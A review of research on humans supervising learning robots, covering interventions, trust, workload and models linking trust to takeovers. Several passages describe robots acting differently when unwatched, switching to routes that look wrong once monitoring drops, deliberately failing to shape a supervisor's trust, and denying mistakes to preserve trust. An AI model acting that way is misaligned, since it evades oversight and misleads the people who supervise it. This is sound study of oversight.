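# Human oversight of learning robots: how supervisors' trust, workload and attention shape their interventions

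## The human supervisor of a robot that is still learning

Some robots learn tasks by practising them in the physical world, usually while a human supervisor watches and steps in if needed. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor stops, corrects or redirects the robot. Roboticists care about interventions because learning robots train on them. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have cared about them for longer, because people who supervise automation in cockpits and control rooms sometimes step in too late, not at all, or when they should have left the machine alone.

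*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm at the University of California, Berkeley, that learned to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. The arm had to line the card up with narrow openings at both ends of the slot and then press down. Slightly too much force tilted the card in the gripper, and too little left it loose. While the arm practised, a person watched with one hand on a SpaceMouse, a controller that steers the arm in three dimensions. After an hour and a half of training, the arm seated the card in all 100 test attempts.

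### One training cycle

The arm's movements come from a policy, which here is a neural network that picks the robot's next action. Before practice starts, the researchers demonstrate the task by steering the arm through 20 to 30 successful insertions. They also train a classifier, a separate program that labels camera images as success or failure.

At each time step of an attempt, the policy receives the camera images and the arm's position and outputs a small movement. The supervisor watches and pushes the SpaceMouse if the card starts to jam or the arm moves somewhere it won't recover from. From that step on, the supervisor's actions replace the policy's. This kind of intervention, in which the supervisor temporarily controls the robot directly, is called a takeover. After some steps the supervisor hands control back, and may take over again later in the same attempt. When the attempt ends,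 the classifier marks the result, a person or a script resets the arm, and the next attempt starts.

Meanwhile, a second program retrains the policy on the stored steps and periodically sends the new version to the arm. It keeps demonstrations in one store and the policy's own steps in another, and puts the supervisor's corrections in both. Each training batch draws equally from the two stores. Because the demonstration store starts out small, the program replays a correction more often than an ordinary practice step, so a few seconds of human steering can strongly influence what the robot does later.

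How retraining uses those steps depends on the method. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy what the human did, given what the robot saw. In reinforcement learning, it learns from a reward, in this case a positive number when the classifier detects a seated card and zero otherwise, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward sooner.

The distinction between imitation and reinforcement learning matters to the supervisor because it determines whether the robot learns from the steps at which the supervisor doesn't intervene. In *RoboCopilot*, Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot with HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a form of imitation learning. During practice, their algorithm adds a step to the training data only if the human has control, so the policy learns nothing directly from the other steps. Under reinforcement learning it learns from those steps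 too, including failures. *OHP-RL* (2026) notes that imitation can do only as well as the quality and coverage of the interventions allow, and that people's corrections may not be the best available. Luo and colleagues trained the memory-card task both ways, with the same number of episodes and a comparable number of interventions. Imitation reached 29% success and reinforcement learning 100%. The robots in both papers really learned.

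### Two jobs in one act

An intervention prevents immediate harm and supplies training data. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) points out that every exploratory mistake on a robot hand with 16 degrees of freedom uses up robot time, resets and attention to the hardware. It therefore makes sense to let a person take over before a failure becomes unrecoverable.

The second job can make a large difference to how well the robot learns. When Luo and colleagues replaced the corrections with 200 demonstrations, success dropped from 100% to 48% with the memory card and from 100% to zero at fitting a car dashboard panel. (Flipping an object in a pan, where a person can hardly intervene, still succeeded 100% of the time without corrections.) The robot can also learn from the timing of an intervention. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses when the human steps in to shape the reward, and the human's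 movements as examples to copy. A supervisor who steps in late because they were looking elsewhere may therefore affect what the robot learns about which situations are acceptable.

These two jobs can conflict. A supervisor concerned only with safety would take over early and finish the task by hand. Luo and colleagues advise against doing this often, because long interventions that keep ending in success lead the learning program to overestimate the value of the robot's situations, and training can become unstable. In their experience, the policy improved faster when the supervisor made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. A good supervisor therefore sometimes lets the robot make a mistake. This advice comes from practitioners' experience, not from a comparison between supervisors.

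Corrections also vary in quality, which makes the training data uneven. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, assumes from the start that interventions are mixed in quality. It also cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the fingers jump and the robot perform worse afterwards. Wu and colleagues used hardware to tackle a similar problem. While their policy runs, the control arms that the supervisor will hold copy the robot's movements, so a takeover begins from the robot's current pose. This hardware does not correct for inattention, however. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, observe that people may rate similar robot actions differently depending on how closely they are paying attention, which gives the robot contradictory lessons.

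### Who decides when to intervene

In Berkeley the supervisor decides when to step in, so the arrangement is human-gated. In a robot-gated arrangement, the robot uses one of several algorithms to decide when to ask for help, and the supervisor can do something else until then.

A user study in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) shows how the supervisor's job differs between human gating and robot gating. Under human gating, participants had to watch several robots continuously and intervene whenever they thought it would increase the number of successes. Under robot gating, they played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs among 24 cards, and switched to a robot as soon as it requested help. The researchers scored the robots' successes and the pairs found, but these scores did not measure how much the robots learned. The card game is a secondary task, a job the supervisor does while supervising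 the robot. Each move between the game and a robot is a context switch. The term also covers a change of control between robot and human.

Human gating requires the supervisor's constant attention, even during long stretches when nothing goes wrong. Robot gating frees that attention but introduces a different kind of miss. If the robot does not detect its own trouble, it will not request help, and a supervisor absorbed in a card game is unlikely to notice the problem.

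In newer work, software makes most of the interventions. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a model that detects unproductive exploration and steers the robot back by itself. Their robots, which were actually learning, needed 57% fewer human interventions than with the best earlier methods, and their average success was 8.6% higher. The follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps manual override as a safety layer. Its human supervisor has less to do than the one in Berkeley and probably gets less practice at intervening.

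### A machine whose skill changes

A supervisor's knowledge of a learning robot's faults becomes outdated as the robot learns, whereas the faults of a fixed machine can be learned once and that knowledge used for years. The memory-card policy went from hopeless to reliable within an hour and a half, so a supervisor relying on what they saw forty minutes earlier would be judging a policy the robot no longer used.

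A robot's skill can also fall during training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a network that keeps training on changing data can lose things it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In Luo and colleagues' imitation-learning runs, the success rate went up and down throughout training. They add that the policy's true success rate was probably lower than the recorded one, because the supervisor stepped in so often and rescued so many attempts. Such rescues can also mislead supervisors, because someone who helps more sees less of what the robot would have done alone.

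### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the research on supervisors is about whether they trust the machine. The most useful definition of trust here comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which brought together work on trust between people and trust in machines. Applied to robots, trust is a person's attitude that the robot will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Trust is distinct from reliance, which is the behaviour of letting the robot carry on.

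Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance by placing them at different points in a chain. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances permit. Often they do not, as when an operator trusts the automation but has no time to switch it on. Workload or confidence in one's own skill can also change what a person does without changing their trust. When the robot is still learning, a supervisor who expects the arm to fail may leave it alone so that it can learn from the failure, and an observer would be wrong to infer trust from this reliance.

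Calibration is how well a supervisor's trust matches what the robot can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust is the opposite error, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

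Lee and See's most relevant idea for a learning robot is temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability and not just long-term ones. A supervisor whose trust reflects the robot's average performance over the past hour will trust it too little if it has been improving, and may interrupt useful practice, but will trust it too much if the latest update made its policy worse.

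Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), participants answered a single item, "Please rate the level of trust you have in your robot teammate", on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings for the three automation strategies compared ranged from 3.04 to 3.54. Other questionnaires use several items. All of them record a person's attitude at the time of answering, and experiments have to establish whether that attitude predicts when the person will take over from the robot.

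### Workload and the NASA-TLX

Workload is broadly the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental and physical capacity, but definitions vary. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* describes two approaches, one that defines workload by the task's external demands and another that defines it by how those demands interact with a particular person's resources. Under the second approach, the same hour of watching a robot can impose a higher workload on a novice than on an expert. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, lean toward this approach and treat workload as the burden on an operator of reaching a given level of performance.

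The NASA-TLX questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. The mental demand item begins "How much mental and perceptual activity was required", and its examples include thinking, deciding, remembering and searching. According to NASA's manual, the respondent marks each scale on a line with 20 equal intervals, and the software converts the mark to a number from 0 to 100. Most lines run from low to high, but performance runs from good to poor, which has confused people, according to the manual.

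In the full procedure the respondent also compares the scales two at a time, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, from 0 to 5. With ratings *r* and weights *w*, the score is

overall workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

A hypothetical supervisor whose job is nearly all watching might rate mental demand 80 (weight 5), temporal demand 60 (weight 4), effort 50 (weight 3), frustration 40 (weight 2), performance 30 (weight 1) and physical demand 10 (weight 0). The weighted score is 60. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that many researchers skip the weighting to save time and report the plain average, called the "raw" TLX. This supervisor's raw score is 45. Some studies have found that the two versions correlate closely, but a reader comparing scores across papers needs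 to know which version each paper uses.

Hart and Staveland themselves state that the ratings have limits. There is no objective amount of workload to check an answer against, and people report only what they noticed and remember. Some feel that their workload must have been low if they performed well. If the robot improves over a session, a single rating at the end also combines a busy first half hour with an idle last one.

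### What effective oversight requires

Trust and workload describe the supervisor's state, but not whether the supervisor can keep the robot out of trouble. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) gives four conditions for effective oversight of AI systems in general: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) had defined these conditions earlier.

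Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, such as that the card is tilting and which movement would straighten it. Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a stop button on a factory robot, which provides only apparent power if it is broken. Time pressure can undermine both, since a few seconds' warning may leave too little time to understand the situation and, in the extreme, too little time to act.

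Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through. Boredom and exhaustion both weaken it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles in a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Self-control also gets harder to maintain as a robot improves, because long runs without failure make it reasonable, for a while, to look at something else.

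Supervisors have fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risks that their role exists to reduce. They may also want the robot to learn fast, and these two aims can conflict, for instance when deciding how long to let a doubtful movement continue.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies the conditions to a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, and the intervention changes what there is to monitor next. It connects monitoring with epistemic access and intervention with causal power. Monitoring can fail because the right information is missing, because the person does not notice it, or because they notice it but misread it. The analysis is conceptual, so it identifies what could go wrong with a robot's supervisor but not how often it does.

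### Kinds of evidence

Formal models use equations to describe how a robot's performance relates to a supervisor's trust or behaviour. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), for example, fitted such equations to data from 51 participants. These models give precise predictions, but the predictions can be wrong. Laboratory experiments let researchers vary one thing, such as when the robot fails, and see what changes in the supervisor. They provide the best evidence about causes, but the sessions are usually short and the stakes low.

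Eye tracking shows where a person looks. A common measure is dwell share, the fraction of viewing time spent on one area, such as the robot or the screen. Dwell share cannot show whether the person understood what they saw. The task also matters when interpreting gaze data. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) recorded people giving demonstrations, with no learning policy to supervise.

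Records of interventions from real training runs show what supervisors did. Researchers usually summarize them with the intervention rate, the share of time steps, trials or episodes in which the supervisor intervenes. Luo and colleagues counted time steps, and their rate fell to 0% by the end of training. They interpret the decline as a sign that the policy was improving, and the test results support this. But their written procedure also instructs the supervisor to intervene often at first and less later, so the decline reflects human habit as well as robot skill. Intervention records also tend to omit the moments when someone should have intervened but did not. Observation outside the laboratory can capture some of those moments, along with the fatigue and competing duties that experiments leave out, but it rarely isolates a cause.

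Studies using any of these methods also differ in whether the robot really learned. In some it did, in others the researchers scripted its apparent improvement, and in many its skill did not change at all. Researchers have a good reason to use scripted or fixed robots, since every participant then faces the same errors. But people supervising a fixed robot can become well calibrated just by gaining experience, because what they learn about the robot stays true. When the robot is learning, they have to keep discarding what they know about it, and only studies in which its skill changes, or seems to, can show how well people do that.

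## Mathematical models that link trust to intervention

A questionnaire at the end of a session gives one trust score, even though the supervisor's trust may have changed several times during the session. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view and object that trust can strengthen or decay over time. They and several other research groups instead model how trust changes as the person and the robot interact.

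Most of these models have two parts. One equation raises trust when the robot succeeds and lowers it when the robot fails. Another turns the current level of trust into a probability that the supervisor will intervene. Nobody can observe trust directly, so the models treat it as a hidden quantity and estimate it from ratings, interventions or both. The inference can then run backwards as well: an unexpected intervention is evidence that trust has dropped, and the robot can plan around that. (Other models predict interventions straight from training records and leave trust out.)

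### Clearing a table

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020) had people work with a robot arm to clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The arm reached for one object at a time, and the person either let it continue or intervened and picked up the object themselves. A successful pick by the robot earned 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. Dropping a bottle carried no penalty, but dropping the can lost 4 points and breaking the glass lost 9. An intervention always scored zero.

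The trust-POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The state consists of the objects still on the table and the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot observes the objects and whether the person intervenes, but it can't observe trust, so it keeps a probability for each trust level and updates these after every pick. It chooses the action with the highest expected total score over the rest of the task.

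After each event, the model draws the new trust level from a normal distribution with mean α × (old trust) + β, where α and β depend on what happened. Trust then determines *b*, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with a particular object, and *b* determines what the person does:

P(stay put) = S(*b* × reward for success + (1 − *b*) × reward for failure), where S(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

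The function S turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. For the glass, the expression inside S is 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*), which is zero when *b* is 0.75. The formula therefore predicts that a person who gives the robot a 90% chance of succeeding with the glass will stay put about 86% of the time, and one who gives it a 50% chance will do so only 5% of the time. The formula works less well for the bottles because, with only one point at stake, the predicted probability of staying put can't exceed 73%, however much the person trusts the robot.

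To test whether including trust improved the fit, Chen and colleagues also fitted a "trust-free" model in which *b* is constant for each object. On data from 222 online participants, the trust-based model had a log-likelihood of −153.37 and the trust-free model −156.40 (closer to zero is better). This is weak support for including trust, because the trust-based model has two coefficients per object instead of one and so should fit a little better anyway.

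The experiments gave stronger results. The robot that ignored trust began with the wine glass because it was the most valuable object, while the trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Among 201 people who watched videos online, interventions were 54% less frequent for the can and 31% less frequent for the glass with the trust-POMDP robot. Among 20 people who worked with a real robot arm, they were 100% and 71% less frequent. Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two robots, but people had seen the trust-POMDP robot succeed more before it reached for the glass. A simple rule of starting with the cheap objects might have worked about as well, but the experiments did not test one.

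The robot's skill was fixed, and in these experiments it never failed, so every intervention was unnecessary. Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that would break the glass 90% of the time and could fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to gauge the person's trust. If the simulated person did not intervene, the robot deliberately dropped the bottles so that the person would trust it less and take the glass themselves. This policy averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for one that maximised trust. No people took part in that comparison, but it supports calibrating trust, because the robot that was bad at a task did better when its supervisor knew this.

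### Inferring trust from takeovers

An earlier model, OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), tracks trust every few seconds. Xu (2016) describes it in full in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*. In the study, participants supervised a simulated drone that followed terrain boundaries, such as highways or coastlines, and took over with a gamepad when it strayed. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the interface prompted them to press a button to report whether their trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same. They also rated their trust after each one-minute session.

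OPTIMo cuts a session into short windows and places trust between 0 and 1 in each. Its first equation predicts trust from the previous window:

expected trust = previous trust + *w*₁ + *w*₂ × performance + *w*₃ × change in performance.

Performance here comes from how often the tracking software failed in that window. The second equation gives the probability of a takeover:

P(takeover) = S(*v*₁ + *v*₂ × trust + *v*₃ × change in trust + *v*₄ × outside cause).

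The program starts with a range of possible trust levels and updates each one with the first equation. It then gives less weight to the levels that make the supervisor's latest action improbable. If the supervisor has just taken over without an outside reason, high trust becomes less likely. Button presses and ratings narrow the range further when they are available.

The "outside cause" term covers takeovers unrelated to lost trust, such as steering the drone to a new target. A model of people supervising learning robots would need this term often, because supervisors sometimes take over to demonstrate a better movement. Without a record of why the person took over, OPTIMo would count such a demonstration as a loss of trust.

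Xu fits a separate set of weights for each person, so *v*₁ can account for a general tendency to micromanage. This fits the data from 21 participants, whose trust ratings depended strongly on who was rating and on how much of the session they had spent intervening, and only weakly on the robot's failures (p = 0.08). *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* also found that people differ in how performance affects their trust, and concluded that only some respond symmetrically to good and bad performance. It classed 59.2% of participants as "ambivalent", 32.6% as "pessimistic" and 8.2% as "optimistic".

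Xu's participants went through the same scenarios twice. Their trust ratings changed significantly between the two runs, but their rate of takeovers did not. This is awkward for models in which trust drives takeovers, because a clear change in trust should also change the takeover rate, unless the change is small or something else offsets it. Xu did not design the study to make the drone improve, and OPTIMo has no term for lasting gains in skill, so this work belongs with the fixed-skill studies.

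### A supervisor with something else to do

Participants in those studies had only the robot to attend to. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) added a secondary task and measured how well people did it. Eleven college students each supervised a simulated mobile robot through 60 attempts to take an item from a grocery shelf. On the 30 hard trials, an obstacle blocked the arm's direct path. When left alone, the robot had a fixed success rate of 96% on easy trials and 75% on hard ones.

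On a second screen, the student had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball for a total of five seconds. The robot stopped and asked for help on 10% of easy trials and 30% of hard ones, and the student then collected the item with a joystick. When it didn't ask, the student could let it continue or interrupt it and take over. After every trial, the student rated their trust on an 11-point scale.

A success by the robot earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, a help request earned 1 and an interruption earned nothing. Letting the robot continue therefore scored better on average than interrupting it whenever its chance of success exceeded 4/7, or about 57%. Even on hard trials, letting it continue gained an average of 1.25 points. A student who knew the true odds would have interrupted only when they saw a particular attempt going wrong.

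The fitted trust equation is

new trust = 0.92 × old trust + effect of the event + random noise.

The table applies it to a student whose trust is currently 7.

| Event | Effect | Expected trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds, easy trial | +0.76 | 7.20 |
| Robot succeeds, hard trial | +0.78 | 7.22 |
| Robot asks for help, easy trial | +0.26 | 6.70 |
| Robot asks for help, hard trial | +0.52 | 6.96 |
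| Robot fails, easy trial | −0.38 | 6.06 |
| Robot fails, hard trial | −0.43 | 6.01 |
| Student interrupts | −0.12 | 6.32 |

Mangalindan and Srivastava interpret the positive values for help requests as a sign that asking for help can repair and increase trust. But the equation also multiplies trust by 0.92 on every trial, so a help request raises trust only when trust is below 6.5 on a hard trial or 3.25 on an easy one. Requests may still repair damaged trust, but under this equation trust above those levels falls slightly even when the robot asks for help.

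A second equation of the same form models "engagement", a score from 0 to 10 that reflects how well the student is doing at the tracking game. Only 19% of engagement carries over from one trial to the next, whereas an event's effect on trust takes about eight trials to fall by half. Engagement tended to be higher when the robot asked for help. The robot had stopped, so the student could finish tracking the ball before picking up the joystick.

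Trust and engagement together predict reliance. For hard trials, with *T* for trust and *G* for engagement,

P(rely) = 1/(1 + e^(−(0.20*T* + 0.40*G* − 2.7))).

With *T* = 8 and *G* = 9, the sum in the inner brackets is 1.6 + 3.6 − 2.7 = 2.5, and the probability of relying on the robot is about 0.92. With *T* = 3 and *G* = 5, the sum is −0.1 and the probability is about 0.48. Trust hardly matters on easy trials because almost nobody interrupts. The sum for those trials is 0.09*T* + 0.08*G* + 3.6, which gives a probability of about 0.99 for both pairs of values.

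A point of engagement counts for twice as much as a point of trust. On hard trials, the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.82 if trust alone drops from 8 to 3, and to 0.71 if engagement alone drops from 9 to 5. Much of what looks like trust in this experiment may therefore be preoccupation with the ball. In line with this, Mangalindan and Srivastava report an interruption rate of 0.095, compared with 0.173 in their earlier study without a tracking game.

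The low-trust, low-engagement case is an extrapolation, though, because average trust was between 6 and 7.4 after most kinds of event, and average tracking performance was 82% to 89%, which corresponds to an engagement of about 8 to 9. Tracking performance also fell below 75% whenever a student interrupted the robot, so low engagement can result from interrupting as well as cause it. The model reduces this problem by using engagement from the previous trial, but a student who has just interrupted may simply be inclined to do it again.

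### Testing a robot that asks for help

Mangalindan and Srivastava then used the model to decide when the robot should ask for help. At the start of each trial, the new policy looked five trials ahead and chose the action with the best expected score. The robot never asked for help on easy trials. On hard trials, it asked if engagement was below 5 or if trust was below a threshold that fell as tracking improved. The robot estimated trust and engagement from the person's interruptions and tracking performance, without seeing any trust ratings.

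Five new participants worked, in random order, with this robot and with a "greedy" one that always tried by itself. The median score was 65.75 with the new policy and 57 with the greedy one. Participants interrupted the new policy 16 times in total and the greedy one 23 times, but this drop is partly automatic, because there is no attempt to interrupt when the robot asks for help. To show that the estimates of trust and engagement helped, the experiment would have needed a third robot that asked for help equally often but at random. With five participants, even the difference in scores is only suggestive.

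*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), a larger study from the same laboratory, had no secondary task. It analysed 33 people over 71 trials each, again with a robot of fixed skill. Its model has two trust levels, high and low, and infers them from behaviour without using ratings. On hard trials, people relied on the robot with probability 0.94 when trust was high and 0.43 when it was low. On easy trials, the probabilities were 1 and 0.97. A policy that asked for help on hard trials when trust was probably low earned a median of 84 points with 18 new participants, compared with 69 for a policy that never asked.

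In both models, trust matters mainly on hard trials, but the models differ in how trust recovers. In the 11-person model, an easy success raises trust almost as much as a hard one. In the 33-person model, an easy success does not restore low trust, while a hard one restores it with probability 0.64. That probability has a standard error of 0.27 because people were seldom in the low-trust state. The models' estimates are therefore least certain for low-trust supervisors, who are the most likely to intervene.

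### Does interrupting lower trust?

In the 11-person experiment, rated trust averaged 7.37 after a success and 6.17 after the student had interrupted the robot. The trust equation gives interruptions a negative effect, and Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that interrupting decreases trust. But it is at least as plausible that students interrupted the robot more because they already trusted it less.

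Trust averaged 6.17 after an interruption and 6.68 after a failure on a hard trial, even though a student who interrupts has not seen the robot fail on that trial. The equation also assigns a larger drop in trust to a failure (−0.43) than to an interruption (−0.12). Working backwards through the equation gives an average trust of about 6.8 before an interruption and about 7.7 before a failure on a hard trial. Much of the low rating after an interruption was therefore probably there before the student touched the joystick.

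Interrupting may still keep trust low. A success would have raised a student's trust from 7 to about 7.2, but a student who takes over never finds out whether the robot would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues likewise found that trust stayed level or fell slightly after interventions. Neither study made people interrupt on randomly chosen trials, which could separate the effect of trust on interrupting from the effect of interrupting on trust.

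Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot's skill. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people choose between sending a robot out alone and controlling it manually while they did a secondary task. The researchers estimate that long explanations were best at repairing trust after a failure, and that denial was best at preventing its loss. Denying mistakes does not improve the robot's deliveries, so preserving trust this way makes it less well calibrated to the robot's ability.

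### Deciding whether to look

Some models predict when supervisors will monitor a robot rather than when they will intervene, since a supervisor who isn't watching can't intervene. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, recruited 79 people, mostly students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round they could watch the robot, with the option of stopping it, or label images for an extra 100 points. If they labelled images and the robot failed, they lost 200 points. Assuming that a watcher would catch every failure, these payoffs made watching worthwhile only for someone who thought the robot had less than a 60% chance of success.

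The fitted probability of watching was 0.721 at the lowest of four trust levels, 0.638 at the second, 0.523 at the third and 0.233 at the highest. Most of the drop came between the top two levels, and people with moderate trust still watched about half the time. The study excluded participants who had watched three rounds or fewer, which probably raised these estimates.

Zahedi and Sreedharan use the relationship to plan the robot's behaviour. At low trust, the robot follows the route the person expects, even if it is inefficient. Once trust is high and the person seldom watches, it switches to a more efficient route that would look wrong to them. This reduced the combined effort of the robot's work and the person's monitoring, compared with always taking the expected route. But the plan assumes that the robot's model of the task is correct, so nothing bad happens when nobody watches. Zahedi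 and Sreedharan acknowledge that a robot with a learned model would have to allow for errors in it, and should then avoid building complete trust.

*To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) treats monitoring as a game. A robot must deliver coffee and a parcel, either safely in two trips or together on one tray, which has a lower cost but might spill the coffee. The robot's planner picks the option with the lower expected cost, given how often the person watches. It makes two trips if the person always watches, so the watching is wasted, and uses one tray if the person never watches. If the supervisor objects to the single tray, no fixed pair of choices by supervisor and robot is stable, so the supervisor's best approach is to watch part of the time.

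How much is enough follows from the costs. Two trips cost the robot 17.80, one tray costs 13.54 if nobody is watching, and being stopped midway costs 26.54. If the person watches for a share *w* of the time, the safe plan is cheaper when

26.54*w* + 13.54(1 − *w*) > 17.80,

which means *w* must be above about 0.33. Sengupta and colleagues call this limit the trust boundary. They use "trust" for the decision not to watch, which is closer to reliance than to the attitude that other researchers measure.

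They then asked 32 engineering students to divide an hour between monitoring the robot and grading exam papers for pay. The optimum was 19.62 minutes of monitoring. On the first of five trials, five students came close, 18 allotted too much time to monitoring and nine too little. With feedback on their scores, most moved towards the optimum by the last two trials. Because the hour was hypothetical and most students finished within five minutes, the study tested whether people can plan their monitoring but not whether they would keep to the plan while bored.

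The game is also a poor model of a learning robot. The robot in the game has a fixed skill level and behaves better because someone might be watching. That possibility doesn't stop a half-trained policy from dropping a memory card, though a supervisor who is watching can catch the error.

### Applying the models to a robot that learns

None of these experiments had a robot that improved with practice, but the 11-person trust equation gives a rough idea of what would happen if its coefficients carried over to one. If every trial is hard and the supervisor always lets the robot carry on, trust settles at about 9.0 for a robot that succeeds 95% of the time and about 6.0 for one that succeeds 75%. If a bad update suddenly cut the success rate from 95% to 75%, trust would still be about 7.5 eight trials later. In Lee and See's terms, the multiplier of 0.92 gives trust fairly low temporal specificity.

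Reliance would change even less. With engagement at 9, the reliance equation gives 0.94 when trust is 9.0 and 0.89 when it is 6.0. If the robot's success rate fell to 50%, the supervisor would still let it carry on 79% of the time once trust had settled, even though doing so would lose points on average. These figures extrapolate well beyond the data, but they suggest that a busy supervisor's interventions could be a poor guide to whether a learning robot has got worse.

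The coefficients may not carry over to learning robots at all. Someone who knows that a robot is learning may forgive early failures, or ignore old successes after an update. Chen and colleagues also found that a success raised trust more when it came early in the task, an effect that an equation with constant coefficients can't reproduce. If early failures also affect trust more, learning robots are at a disadvantage, because they tend to fail most at the start.

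The data also include few of the events that matter most. An interruption rate of 0.095 over 11 people's trials works out at roughly 50 to 60 interruptions in total, and the robot failed on only about a dozen easy trials. In the 33-person study, Mangalindan and colleagues recruited 39 people but excluded six for reasons that included inattention and constantly checking their phones. Excluding them gives a cleaner estimate of how trust affects reliance, but it also removes distraction that real supervisors experience.

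A single number for trust may also be too crude. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes work that divides trust into performance aspects, such as reliability, and moral aspects, such as sincerity. Dividing trust by the robot's skills may be more useful for a supervisor, who could trust an arm to line up a memory card but not to press it in. Rezaei Khavas also warns that researchers who infer trust from behaviour must first show that the behaviour reflects it. A supervisor's interventions may also reflect confidence in their own skill, which none of these equations includes.

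Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes fixed capabilities, and suggest adding the robot's capability to the state. The robot would then have to estimate both how good it is and how good the supervisor thinks it is. That would be difficult during training, when frequent interventions hide many of the outcomes the robot would need to distinguish the two.

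## Laboratory tests of whether trust ratings predict takeovers

In equations that link trust to intervention, a supervisor who trusts a robot less is assumed to intervene more. Experimenters can check this by asking people how much they trust a machine and recording when they take control of it. Comparisons between people show a weak link. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 published correlations between rated trust and reliance, which averaged 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ratings seem more useful for following one person over time, especially alongside that person's rating of how well they could do the job unaided.

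Almost none of the machines in these experiments learned. Some kept the same level of skill throughout, and others failed on a schedule the researchers had set.

### The pasteurization plant

The best-known experiments are in Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). In each of two experiments, six people ran a simulated plant that pasteurized milk. A pump sent raw milk from a vat to a heater, and the operator tried to pasteurize as much of it as possible without burning it. The operator could rely on the pump to set its own flow rate, or take over by switching it to manual and typing in the rates.

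Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Some pumps ran at exactly the rate the operator requested. Others always pumped 10% more, or varied at random around that rate. The display could be accurate or wrong in the same two ways, which made nine combinations of pump and display. A pump kept the same fault for a whole session, so its reliability was fixed. After each run, operators marked their trust on a line running from "none at all" to "extremely high".

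Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one pump function spread to the others, but not to the rest of the plant. Operators left automation running and watched it less when they trusted it, and took over when they distrusted it. Muir and Moray reported a "high positive correlation" between trust and use. In *The dynamics of trust* (2000), Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan also found that trust was related to how operators divided tasks, though less strongly when their partner was human.

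The evidence for that high correlation is weak. Patton lists two correlations between trust and use from Muir and Moray's paper, −0.16 and 0.71. If each of the six people counts as one data point, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from about −0.24 to 0.97, so even the larger correlation is compatible with no relation between trust and use.

Jieun Lee ran the experiment twice more with Japanese students, and the results differed again.

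| | Muir and Moray | Jieun Lee, first replication | Jieun Lee, second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 6 per experiment | 9 | 10 |
| Time in automatic mode | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Correlation of trust with automatic use | −0.16 and 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

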